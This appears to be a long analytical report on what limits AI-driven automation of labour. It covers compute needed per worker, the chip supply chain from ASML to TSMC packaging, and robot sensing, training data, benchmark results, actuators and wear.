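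Combining Epoch's results with GPT-5's 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work gives a second estimate of workers per eight chips:

| Input tokens for each 1,000 written | Tokens written per rack per second | Workers per eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 420,000 | 730 to 7,300 |
| 25,000 | 125,000 | 220 to 2,200 |
| 128,000 | 10,000 | 18 to 180 |

Epoch considers 25,000 input tokens typical of AI systems that write software, though long sessions can exceed 128,000. At 25,000 tokens, and if each rack draws about 150 kilowatts including cooling, a gigawatt would replace 13 to 130 million workers. Stronger models would replace fewer workers per gigawatt because they need more resources to produce each token. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, costs 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch guesses that about half of GPT-5.5's price is profit, so producing each of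 its tokens probably takes about four times the resources.

Even so, AI is cheap for the work it can do. A software engineer might charge $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. At GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million tokens, the same number of tokens would cost $3 to $30, plus a charge for the input. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed likewise estimates that AI costs less than 10 percent as much as an engineer for tasks that models complete reliably. Yet he calculates that existing chips could replace only about 1 percent of the world's knowledge workers. That is far fewer than the Kimi estimates for short inputs imply, but consistent with those for long inputs.

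These results suggest that Carlsmith's central estimate is reasonable for office work, to within about a factor of ten. They provide little evidence about physical work, because no system does it well enough to measure. Bara's range for dexterous robots runs from Carlsmith's central estimate to a thousand times that figure.

### How the industry makes an AI chip

Chipmakers print circuits on discs of silicon, called wafers, by projecting patterns onto them with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML sold 17 of these machines in the third quarter of 2026, for about $270 million each. It plans to produce many more but still expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and some customers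 already want to order machines for 2030.

2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks* gives forecasts to 2030, though it consists only of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel. According to the notes, ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, which fits the latest quarter, and should make about 100 a year by 2030. The notes also give a figure of 3.5 machines for each gigawatt of AI chips, presumably with the machines working for a year. About 700 machines should exist by 2030, so they could make at most 200 gigawatts of AI chips if they made nothing else.

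The machines go to chip factories, known as fabs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced AI chips, and in 2026 nearly every major design moved to its 3-nanometre process at once. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expected the 3-nanometre lines to run at more than 100 percent of capacity in the second half of the year, as TSMC can send some production steps to other fabs. SemiAnalysis also expected TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two more years.

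TSMC gave a similar account. Early in 2026, its chief executive told investors that its most advanced lines could meet only about a third of demand (Maruccia, *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*). TSMC was converting an unfinished plant in Japan to its 2-nanometre process and hurrying to make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona, but neither line would start production before 2027. In September, both processes were still in short supply, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

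Memory is scarce too. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor to shorten the distance data travels. The Decoder estimates that HBM takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same capacity, and expects the next generation, HBM4, to take nearly four times as many. Each wafer switched to HBM therefore removes much more memory from the supply for phones and laptops than it adds for AI. Higher memory prices have in turn weakened demand for smartphones, which frees capacity at TSMC for AI processors. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now used for smartphones would be enough for 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, though each chip would also need HBM.

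Memory makers are responding by buying more equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects its sales of equipment for memory production to rise by about 75 percent in 2026, compared with more than 45 percent for EUV machines overall. But new equipment takes time to start producing memory, and the AI industry will need more memory per processor if inputs keep getting longer.

The final step is packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. TSMC's main method is called CoWoS, and forecasts of its growth differ. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a similar figure for 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) relays a slower forecast from the Taiwanese press, with 130,000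 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. Capacity would double in about one year under the faster forecasts and in two under the slower one. None of these figures comes from a published TSMC plan.

Chen says packaging equipment now takes seven to nine months to arrive, up from the three to six months that Tom's Hardware gives as the earlier norm. Testing is also slowing production. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. TSMC has alternatives to building everything itself. GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker, will supply one component of the package from 2028, and TecnoAndroid reports that Intel's rival method could reach the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 wafers a month that year.

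Despite these shortages, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. But some of that growth has come from sources that will run out. AI chips accounted for just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, and SemiAnalysis expects 86 percent in 2027. That shift would increase the supply of AI chips by about 45 percent, and it can hardly happen again. Spending on AI hardware and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 percent of world output, so it cannot keep growing by 70 percent a year for long unless the world economy grows faster.

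### Would advanced chips run short first?

People who expect chips to hold back an automated economy mainly cite lead times. The AI boom began in late 2022, yet TSMC's annual investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025, and the chip shortage will probably last into 2028. When Cotra and Lee debated self-sufficient AI, Cotra herself said that TSMC was the bottleneck in AI hardware and was not expanding fast enough.

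Much of this delay was a choice, however. TSMC has to commit to its fabs for decades, and if the boom collapsed it would have idle production lines, as chipmakers did after the pandemic. It underestimated demand but revised its plans quickly. By July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, it expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated. The industry's pace from 2022 to 2025 was therefore that of an industry that doubted demand would last, and it could probably expand faster if it were sure.

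*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* bases its case on learning rather than investment, and argues that even perfect analysis could not replace tests on real wafers. ("AGI" means AI that can do most things people can.) A chip passes through thousands of production steps that interact in ways nobody fully understands, so to raise the yield, the share of chips that work, engineers have to run wafers and see where the defects appear. A wafer typically spends around three months in a fab, so no engineer, human or artificial, can see the result of a change to an early step much sooner. AI could still test many changes in parallel and learn more from each wafer. The argument is strongest for new processes, because a fab that copies a mature process already has most of the settings. Lee adds that much of this knowledge exists only in the heads of fab workers.

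Binder thinks semiconductors are too small a share of total capital to be the bottleneck. He puts productive capital in the United States, including roads and utilities, at about $34 trillion, or roughly $210,000 for each of the country's approximately 160 million workers. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the data centre capacity needed to replace a worker costs $3,200, or 1.5 percent of the capital per worker, and only about half of that $3,200 pays for chips. Even if spending on chips were several times higher, it would still be a small share of total capital.

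Binder also says that an economy can make up for long lead times by building more at once. If a fab takes three years to build and the number needed doubles every year, the economy will need eight fabs in three years for each one it has today, so seven must be under construction for every one in operation. This is possible in principle but would require an enormous expansion of ASML, its suppliers and other fab equipment makers. Critics reasonably doubt that money alone could bring this about in such a complex industry. They add that chips might become the bottleneck at the economy's fourth doubling even if they were not at the first. Binder's calculation also applies to an economy already organised for rapid growth, and the present chip industry is far from that.

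Older chips would avoid part of the problem, because fabs can make them with deep ultraviolet machines instead of EUV machines, whose production is hard to increase. ASML sold 85 deep ultraviolet machines in the same quarter as its 17 EUV machines. Nvidia's V100, one of these older chips, performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and cost about $10,000 when Carlsmith wrote in 2020. At his central estimate, replacing a worker would take two or three V100s, costing about $23,000. They would use roughly seven times as much electricity as the newer server, a serious problem at scale, but the chips would still cost less than half a year's pay for many of the workers they replaced. Older chips would not avoid every shortage, because the V100 also used high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging.

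Nearly all of these arguments depend on how much compute it takes to do a worker's job. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a data centre costs $320,000 per worker, more than all the other capital the worker uses, and the cost of the V100s rises from $23,000 to $2.3 million. Binder accepts that chips could slow growth a great deal if AI needed a thousand times more compute than he assumes, though he expects falling running costs to remove this constraint before long. The 200 gigawatts of chips that EUV machines might make in 2030 would replace 2.2 billion workers if each job took 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but 22 million if it took 10¹⁷.

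Chips for office work are already in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run models of a given size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. The demand figure is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows which models produce the tokens, but the price of renting AI chips also rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Physical work is likely to be limited first by a shortage of robots. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, 20 million H100s could replace about 330 million workers, while Cotra put the production of humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands a year. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead, the same chips could replace only 3.3 million workers, and office work and robots would compete for them.

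## Sensors and data on physical work

A computer that controls a robot can respond only to what its sensors detect. To free a seized bolt, it has to locate the bolt, track the angles of the robot's joints, measure how hard the wrench is pushing, and detect when the wrench starts to slip. Machines measure positions and forces well, often better than people do. Touch and slip are much harder to measure, and roboticists disagree about how much manual work a robot can learn without sensing them.

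### What a robot can sense

A digital camera's chip has millions of light-sensitive cells that turn light into electric charge, which the chip measures. A single picture doesn't give distances directly, so robots compare the views from two cameras or time how long pulses of infrared light take to return. Clear plastic and polished metal cause errors in many depth sensors. Human eyes see fine detail only near the centre of view and have to keep moving, while a camera records the whole picture about equally sharply. Eyes cope better, though, when a scene has both glare and deep shadow. A robot's hand hides whatever it is holding, so many robots have extra cameras on their wrists.

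Encoders measure the angles of a robot's joints. In one common type, light shines through a slotted disc that turns with the shaft, and a detector reads the pattern. An encoder that distinguishes 131,072 positions per turn can locate the tip of a metre-long arm to about a twentieth of a millimetre, as long as the gears have no play and the arm doesn't bend. People sense their joints partly through muscle spindles, which respond to a muscle's length and stretch. With their eyes shut, most people can place a fingertip only to within about a centimetre.

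Force sensors usually contain strain gauges, thin strips of metal foil glued to a part that bends very slightly under load. Stretching a strip raises its electrical resistance. A set of gauges in a robot's wrist can measure pushes in three directions and twists about three axes. A cheaper method estimates force from the current that a motor draws, although friction in the gears hides small forces. In people, Golgi tendon organs sense force by responding to muscle tension. A good wrist sensor is more precise, but it measures only the total force on the hand, not which part of which finger is touching what.

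For that, a robot needs many small sensors spread over its skin. Some robot fingertips have a grid of cells whose electrical properties change under pressure. Others have a soft gel pad with a tiny camera behind it, and software works out an object's shape from how the gel deforms. These pads can detect finer details than a human fingertip, but they cover very little of the hand and wear out. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, with some 1,000 at the tip of each finger. *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, takes this count from work by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson. Some of the receptors respond to gentle indentation, others to vibration or to stretching of the skin.

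Slip depends on friction, which a camera can't measure directly. If two fingers hold an object of weight *W*, each must press with a force of at least

*W* / (2μ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction. A half-kilogram steel part weighs about 5 newtons. With dry rubber pads and a μ of 0.5, each finger has to press with 5 newtons, but a film of oil that lowers μ to 0.1 raises this to 25 newtons. Gripping everything that hard would crush many objects. People solve the problem with Meissner corpuscles, nerve endings that pick up the faint vibrations of an object starting to slide, and they tighten their grip within about a tenth of a second. A robot can detect the same vibrations with a pressure sensor in its fingertip, or track how marks on a gel pad shift. Few robots at work have either.

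### Sensors in the plant

Factories and mines also need instruments to monitor their equipment and materials. A thermocouple, made of two different metals joined at the tip, produces a small voltage that depends on temperature. Other instruments measure pressure, flow, liquid level and vibration, and controllers use the readings to adjust valves and motors many times a second. In an underground mine, sensors track methane, airflow and rock movement, while chemical analysis of samples shows how much metal the ore contains.

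Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, argue that networked sensors have produced a lot of data but little action. Industrial sensors could flag an anomaly, for instance, but could not prevent the failure. Suppliers used incompatible formats, which made it expensive to combine readings from different makers. Devices needed constant servicing, software updates failed, security certificates expired, and owners abandoned equipment in the field. The article does not count these failures, and its criticism fits cheap wireless devices better than oil refineries, where automatic controls have acted on sensor readings for decades. An AI that can translate between formats would remove some of the cost of combining readings, but a person or machine would still have to replace a worn-out sensor at the top of a chimney.

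Instruments also measure only what engineers expected to matter. An experienced operator may notice an odd smell, a change in the sound of a pump or dust of the wrong colour. Microphones, cameras and gas sensors could record most of this, but until recently few owners had reason to install them because no software could use the recordings.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner and ran a humanoid robot laboratory at MIT. He now works at a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment. His essay discusses plans by two humanoid makers, Figure and Tesla, to train robots on video of people at work. Tesla's staff, for example, wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while folding T-shirts.

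Brooks notes that the great successes of machine learning came in speech, images and text, which engineers already had good ways to record and prepare for a computer. Speech software works on sound cut into frames of about 25 milliseconds and sorted by frequency, a technique that grew out of telephone engineering. Image software keeps neighbouring pixels together, and its design drew on studies of vision in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text split into tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Brooks says there is no equivalent for touch because people have never developed a way to capture it, store it and play it back. A video of manual work therefore leaves out much of the information that guided the worker's hands.

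To show how much touch matters, Brooks points to two films from Johansson's laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she fumbles repeatedly, drops matches and takes four times as long. Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of skill, because current methods go straight from sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

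The match films are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the woman did light the match and had learned to do it when her fingertips worked. A reader of the essay objected that software could learn the same task from other inputs from the start. Another mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory jobs demand, and that without touch nobody could reach into a bag, recognise the objects and pull out the right one. He claims only that ordinary cameras alone will not be enough, and has no objection to infrared, ultrasonic or other sensors.

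That makes the claim easier to defend but less of an obstacle for robot makers, who are adding other sensors. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, a roboticist's reply to Brooks, says that everyone in the field knows about the missing data. Figure's newest robot has touch sensors in its hands, and the humanoid maker 1X can estimate how hard its robot is gripping from the tension in the robot's tendons. Wrist cameras can see into a cupboard and show when an object deforms. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate between Cotra and Lee, compared this to the way self-driving cars use radar and lidar to make up for the limits of their cameras.

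Adding a sensor doesn't by itself produce recordings of skilled people using it. A person who controls a robot remotely usually can't feel what it touches, so these demonstrations don't show how to respond to touch. Brooks describes a partial solution built by a group at MIT, in which the operator wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres away. The robot hand copies the operator's finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect, while the operator feels resistance at the joints.

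Binder doubts that fine touch is necessary. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses that have no sense of touch, and workers have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. But both examples involve more feeling than he suggests. A hook's cable pulls on a shoulder harness, so the wearer can tell how hard it grips, and early mechanical manipulators passed forces back to the operator's hands. Surgical robots are better evidence for his view, because surgeons operated for more than two decades through machines that gave them almost no force feedback, although they could draw on years of handling tissue directly. Binder adds that robots won't need to hold tools made for human hands, because the tool can be part of the arm. Lee, though much more sceptical about robots, likewise says that machines with bigger knobs could make up for clumsy robot hands.

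### How robots learn

Most of the new general-purpose robots run vision-language-action models. These take in camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "put the shoes on the rack", and they output the next short stretch of movement. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), by the robotics team of the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a typical training method. It adjusts the model π so that the average of

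log π(*a* | *o*, *l*)

over all recordings is as high as possible. Here *o* is what the cameras and other sensors report at one moment, *l* is the instruction, and *a* is the movement that came next in the recording. This amounts to imitation, so a great deal depends on the recordings.

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely by moving a second copy of its arms or using a virtual reality headset. The recordings fit the robot exactly, but they are slow to make, and every operator needs a robot. Brooks quotes his colleague, the roboticist Benjie Holson, who describes people recording the same 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times. Holson guesses from videos that robots trained this way are accurate to 1–3 centimetres, which is good enough to fold a towel.

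Hand-held grippers let people collect data without robots. A person uses a gripper fitted with a camera to do ordinary jobs in homes, offices and factories. Xiaomi gathered more than 100,000 hours of recordings this way. It used another AI model to caption them in about two weeks, because people would have taken far too long. Xiaomi then used about 10,000 more hours, mostly from robots, to adapt its model to robot arms and everyday instructions. Generalist first trained *GEN-1*, a model announced in April 2026, on half a million hours that people recorded with wearable devices, with no robot data. People can feel what they are doing through such devices, so their movements reflect touch even when the recording doesn't include it.

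Video of people using their bare hands is cheaper still. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure is spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film themselves doing chores. But a human hand moves differently from a robot's, and video doesn't show how hard the person's hand squeezes.

Simulation lets thousands of virtual robots practise at once without breaking anything. It works well for walking, which involves fairly simple contact between feet and ground. Cloth, friction and soft materials are harder to simulate accurately, so a skill learned in simulation may fail on a real robot.

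Robots can also improve by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The robot attempts a task, something scores the result, and training makes the successful movements more likely. A robot trained this way can outdo the people it learned from. The GEN-1 model, which combines reinforcement learning with other techniques, folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, and can work faster than its human demonstrators. The robot can also learn to use touch sensors whose signals no operator could feel. But reinforcement learning takes many attempts, and a person or machine has to reset the objects after each one.

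### Hours of robot data

Physical Intelligence spent a year collecting about 10,000 hours of robot data for its first model, π0, according to *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*. Language models learn from many trillions of tokens. If a language model uses ten trillion tokens and a person thinks at the rate Epoch AI assumes, 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, the text corresponds to about 330 million hours of human thought. That is about 33,000 times π0's robot data and 670 times GEN-1's half a million hours.

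At $20 an hour, recording 330 million hours would cost less than $7 billion in wages. Figure's billion dollars would pay for 50 million hours if all of it went to the people filming. It seems far too pessimistic to predict, as one commenter on Brooks's essay did, that matching even the language model GPT-3 with handmade data would cost trillions of dollars and take 100 years. But nobody knows how many hours of recorded manual work are as useful for training as an hour of text. Video contains far more raw data than text, but much of it is repetitive.

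The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. Physical Intelligence compared a later model, π0.5, with versions trained without part of its data. The full version followed instructions correctly in 86 percent of trials. The version trained without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes did so in 66 percent.

Xiaomi's tests show roughly how much more data can help. The company trained versions of its model on up to 20,000 hours of data from hand-held grippers, adapted each version to robots, and tested them in unfamiliar rooms. The robots succeeded 26 percent of the time without the gripper data, 53 percent with 2,500 hours, and 75 percent with 20,000 hours. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47 to 25 percent, or by about a fifth with each doubling of the data. If that continued, reducing failures to 1 percent would take about 15 more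 doublings, or well over half a billion hours. Three doublings are weak evidence for what 15 more would do, and better methods could greatly reduce the data needed. A model twice the size reached 79 percent with the same 20,000 hours.

### Practised tasks and unfamiliar places

GEN-1 shows how reliable a robot can become at a task it has practised. In Generalist's own tests, robots succeeded about 99 percent of the time at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, each after about an hour of robot data. Without the half-million hours of earlier training, they averaged 19 percent. One robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. At 12 seconds a box, a 1 percent failure rate still means three failures an hour. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried fell short of 99 percent, and that some jobs need a higher success rate than that.

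Success rates are lower in new surroundings. Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where the robots had never been. It counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports a success rate of 56 percent, compared with 9 percent for a version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. This is strong evidence that data from people can transfer to robots. Xiaomi's four tests also used new rooms and objects, but the tasks, such as storing shoes and packing a bag, were in the training data.

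Some models can carry a skill over to a different robot. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's model shows the first signs of recombining skills it learned separately. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization flaws included* describes a test in which an industrial robot folded T-shirts with 80 percent success, although the company had no folding data for that robot. Experienced teleoperators did about as well on their first try. They had to work through the robot's arms and cameras, so their greater intelligence gave them no advantage at first, though they would presumably have improved with practice.

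Nearly all of these figures come from the companies that built the models. Tests by others tend to produce lower scores, although rivals have an interest in making their own models look better. *LM-X* (2026) gave three models the same training demonstrations for seven real-world tasks, then ran 20 trials of each task. Its own model did best, ahead of GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. π0.5 scored 36 percent, and 40 percent in a similar comparison by Xiaomi, but it scored 83 percent in Physical Intelligence's own test on different tasks. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), an academic benchmark, tested seven models in more than 800 attempts. ACT, an older and much smaller imitation method, succeeded 18 percent of the time in familiar conditions and 8 percent in unfamiliar ones.

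General-purpose language models can also control robots by writing code. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports on a November 2026 test of nine such models by the firm Artificial Analysis. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with a camera in its head, in rooms it had not seen before. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, but no model got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes. Every model could steer the robot through a warehouse. Grasping was the persistent problem, and the models succeeded in moving a box only by pressing it between the robot's palms.

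| Model | Test | Success | Size of test | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 | Three chores in unfamiliar homes | 56% | 30 homes | Figure |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Four known tasks, new rooms and objects | 75–79% | 4 tasks | Xiaomi |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | New tasks, about 9 hours of data each | 75% | 40 trials | Xiaomi |
| LM-X | Tasks practised beforehand | 73.5% | 140 trials | LM-X team |
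| GR00T N1.7 | Same tasks | 50.7% | 140 trials | LM-X team |
| π0.5 | Same tasks | 36.4% | 140 trials | LM-X team |
| ACT | Table-top tasks, unfamiliar conditions | 8% | 40 trials | VLA-REPLICA team |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ten tasks in simulation | 61% | 100 trials | Artificial Analysis |

Scores for single tasks are unreliable because each task is tested only a few times. In ten trials, a robot that succeeds half the time has about a one-in-three chance of scoring three or fewer, or seven or more.

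These results count against the strongest reading of Brooks's argument. Xiaomi's model uses only camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, with no touch sensors, yet it refilled a printer with paper in 70 percent of trials and could pack phones into boxes. These tasks need more care than folding towels. Holson had also proposed fifteen "Olympic" challenges for humanoids, such as cleaning peanut butter off their own hands. Within three months of Brooks's essay, Physical Intelligence reported in a post titled "Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics" that its latest model had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks after extra training.

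But cameras can see nearly everything that matters in these tasks. None of them involves feeling for a nut behind a pump or starting a screw in a hidden thread, and on such work Brooks may well be right. His timeline also concerns profitable use, and robots still need a lot of human help. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service in which customers upload their own data and retrain the model for each application. One customer, quoted by Physical Intelligence, packs orders with the company's models and says they tire its "remote intervention team" less, so people evidently still step in when the robots get stuck.

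### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Recordings can capture how a person folds a shirt, but much skilled work depends on tacit knowledge, which workers have never put into words and may not be able to. In the debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, and he doubts that the manuals cover all of it.

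Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI systems on this work because automating it is profitable. She adds that future systems may be so good at learning that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and work out the rest by experiment.

Her first answer depends on recording the work while the experts are still doing it. Chip factories are a good place to start because their machines already keep detailed logs of settings and measurements. The logs are less likely to show why an engineer changed a setting or what she had noticed beforehand, but cameras and microphones worn by staff could capture some of that. Lee questions whether the incentive is as strong as Cotra thinks, because replacing the staff would save their salaries without necessarily making a factory run faster. Collier and Cotra reply that the main gain would come from building more factories,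 particularly in countries that lack trained workers. That seems right for chips while demand so far exceeds supply. Collier points out that the incentive may be weaker for the many small suppliers further up the chain. An unusual pump at a single quarry might never justify its own training project, and Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle such cases.

Learning by experiment would matter most there. IoT Tech News reports an early hint of it in GEN-1.5, a successor to GEN-1, which averaged 59 percent success on ten tasks after a single demonstration of each, with no further training. Dropping a block does almost no harm, but a bad guess in a chip factory can ruin a batch of wafers that takes about three months to make.

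Lee's scenario is also harsher than a real transition, in which experts could work alongside the machines for years. He thinks an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a competitive cost. Those cameras would record the kind of work now missing from the data, including the small corrections workers make when an instruction turns out to be wrong.

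## Robot bodies and their manufacture

A humanoid robot usually has 20 to 40 powered joints. Each contains a motor, gears or a screw to multiply the motor's force, an encoder to measure the joint's angle, and electronics to control the current. These components largely determine how strong, precise and durable the robot is. They also make up 40 to 60 percent of the total cost of the robot's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*.

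### Inside a joint

In most robot motors, current flows through copper coils, whose magnetic field pushes against permanent magnets on the rotor. The turning force, or torque, rises roughly in proportion to the current, but the heat in the coils rises with the square of the current. Doubling the torque therefore produces about four times the heat, and a motor that can lift a load for a second may overheat if it holds that load for several minutes. Holding a 5-kilogram toolbox at arm's length takes about 30 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder, not counting the weight of the arm.

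Small motors turn fast but weakly, so most joints have a reducer, a precision gear unit that trades speed for torque. With a gear ratio of *N*, the joint turns *N* times more slowly than the motor and, apart from friction, *N* times as strongly. *X2-N* (2026), which describes a humanoid that can also roll on wheels, lists two similar joint units. One has a ratio of 36 and reaches 20 newton-metres and 130 turns a minute. The other weighs only 50 grams more, has a ratio of 72, and reaches 40 newton-metres and 65 turns a minute.

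Gears also keep the motor cooler. In Kid Cosmo, an entertainment robot described in *From Screen to Stage* (2025), the load on the knee would have overheated the motor, so the engineers added a 3:1 gearbox. The motor can then hold the same load with about a third of the current, which produces about a ninth of the heat.

High gear ratios, however, add friction and increase the motor's inertia as felt at the joint, which grows with the square of the gear ratio, according to *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025). At a ratio of 100, it is 10,000 times the motor's own inertia. An arm geared like this can't give way quickly when it hits something. *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (Humanoid.guide, 2026) gives typical ratios of 50 to 160 for arms and only 5 to 10 for legs, which have to absorb a shock at every step.

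Humanoids use three main kinds of reducer:

- In a planetary gearbox, a central "sun" gear drives several smaller gears that roll around inside a toothed ring. The small gears share the load, so these gearboxes suit hips and thighs.
- In a strain-wave gear, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on the outside. The plug presses the cup's teeth into a rigid ring that has two more teeth than the cup. If the cup has 200 teeth, each turn of the motor moves it by two of them, so the ratio is 100. These gears are compact and precise, and common in wrists.
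- In a cycloidal reducer, a lobed disc wobbles around inside a ring of pins. It withstands shocks well and often goes into elbows.

Knees and ankles often use a screw instead. The motor spins a nut on a threaded rod, and the rod pushes on the limb. *A Dual-Cam Parallel Elastic Actuator with Shared Gas-Spring Compensation for Humanoid Ankles* (2026) sets a requirement of 127 newton-metres of torque for the ankle of a 65-kilogram robot. If the rods act 5 centimetres from the ankle's axis, they have to push with about 2,500 newtons, the weight of about 250 kilograms.

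The drive electronics turn commands into current. In the two-armed robot of *AthenaZero* (2026), each motor's controller compares the joint's position with its target, works out the speed needed to close the gap, and sets the current needed to reach that speed. The robot's main computer updates the targets 1,000 times a second. Precision also depends on backlash, the free play between gear teeth. *AthenaZero* reports at most 0.0008 radians of backlash in the robot's gears. In a shoulder, that would let a hand 70 centimetres away move about half a millimetre. A robot with this much play could not align a pump shaft to within a few hundredths of a millimetre just by moving its arm to a calculated position. It would need to measure the alignment and correct it, as a fitter does.

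Makers usually advertise a joint's peak torque, which Sunbeam calls misleading. Climbing stairs takes a steady effort at low speed, so the important measure is how long the knee can work before it overheats. When a person walks, the ankle does most of its work while turning at 8 to 12 radians a second. The *X2-N* ankle has a top speed of 65 turns a minute, or 6.8 radians a second, so it could not reproduce a human push-off at any torque, though a robot with wheels has less need to.

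McKinsey calls the battery the main obstacle to longer running times. Its *Humanoid robots* reports that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last eight to twelve. A robot with a battery of about 2 kilowatt-hours would therefore draw 500 to 1,000 watts on average. At that rate, a full shift would take 4 to 12 kilowatt-hours, or some 20 to 60 kilograms of lithium-ion cells, and the robot would use still more power to carry them. Swappable packs should largely solve the problem in a warehouse, but they help less on a roof or deep in a mine.

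### Wear and breakdowns

A gear's life falls steeply as the load rises. *BiPathCPG* (2026) tested two compact gearboxes by having each swing a 1-kilogram weight back and forth. At peak torques of about 8 newton-metres, both ran for 12 hours, or about 13,000 swings, with negligible wear. With a longer arm, the peaks reached about 28 newton-metres, and both gearboxes stripped a gear within 45 minutes, after fewer than 1,000 swings. The weight accounted for only 11 of the 28 newton-metres. The rest came mostly from inertia when the arm reversed direction, so software that moves a robot smoothly can make its gears last longer.

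Robot fingers are especially prone to wear and breakage because they have little room for strong parts. *Everyday Finger* (2024) describes a finger designed for a million cycles, which should last two years if it picks up 60 objects an hour for 12 hours a day. At a factory pace of one part every 15 seconds around the clock, it would reach a million cycles in three months. In the tests of *TriFinger* (2020), a finger's drive belt broke after 79 days of continuous fast motion. Wires also fail, and Reflex, a company in Brooklyn, wants those in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

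A robot with many joints breaks down far more often than any one of them. If each of *n* joints fails at random once every *m* hours on average, and any failure stops the robot, the average time between breakdowns is

*m* / *n*

A robot with 30 joints that each average 10,000 hours between failures breaks down about every 333 hours, or every two weeks of continuous work. To average a year between breakdowns, it would need joints that average more than 260,000 hours.

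Nobody seems to have published such a figure for a humanoid at work. The best-documented trials count hours and parts:

- One Figure 02 robot worked more than 1,250 hours over eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, about one every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that it performed a single operation throughout, in an area prepared for it.
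- At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, 15 Kuavo robots handled 60,000 parts in a year with a success rate above 98 percent. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives their running time as about 1,000 hours. At 35 to 40 seconds a part, 60,000 parts take 600 to 700 hours, so the 1,000 hours must be the total for all the robots. Each then worked about 70 hours in the year.
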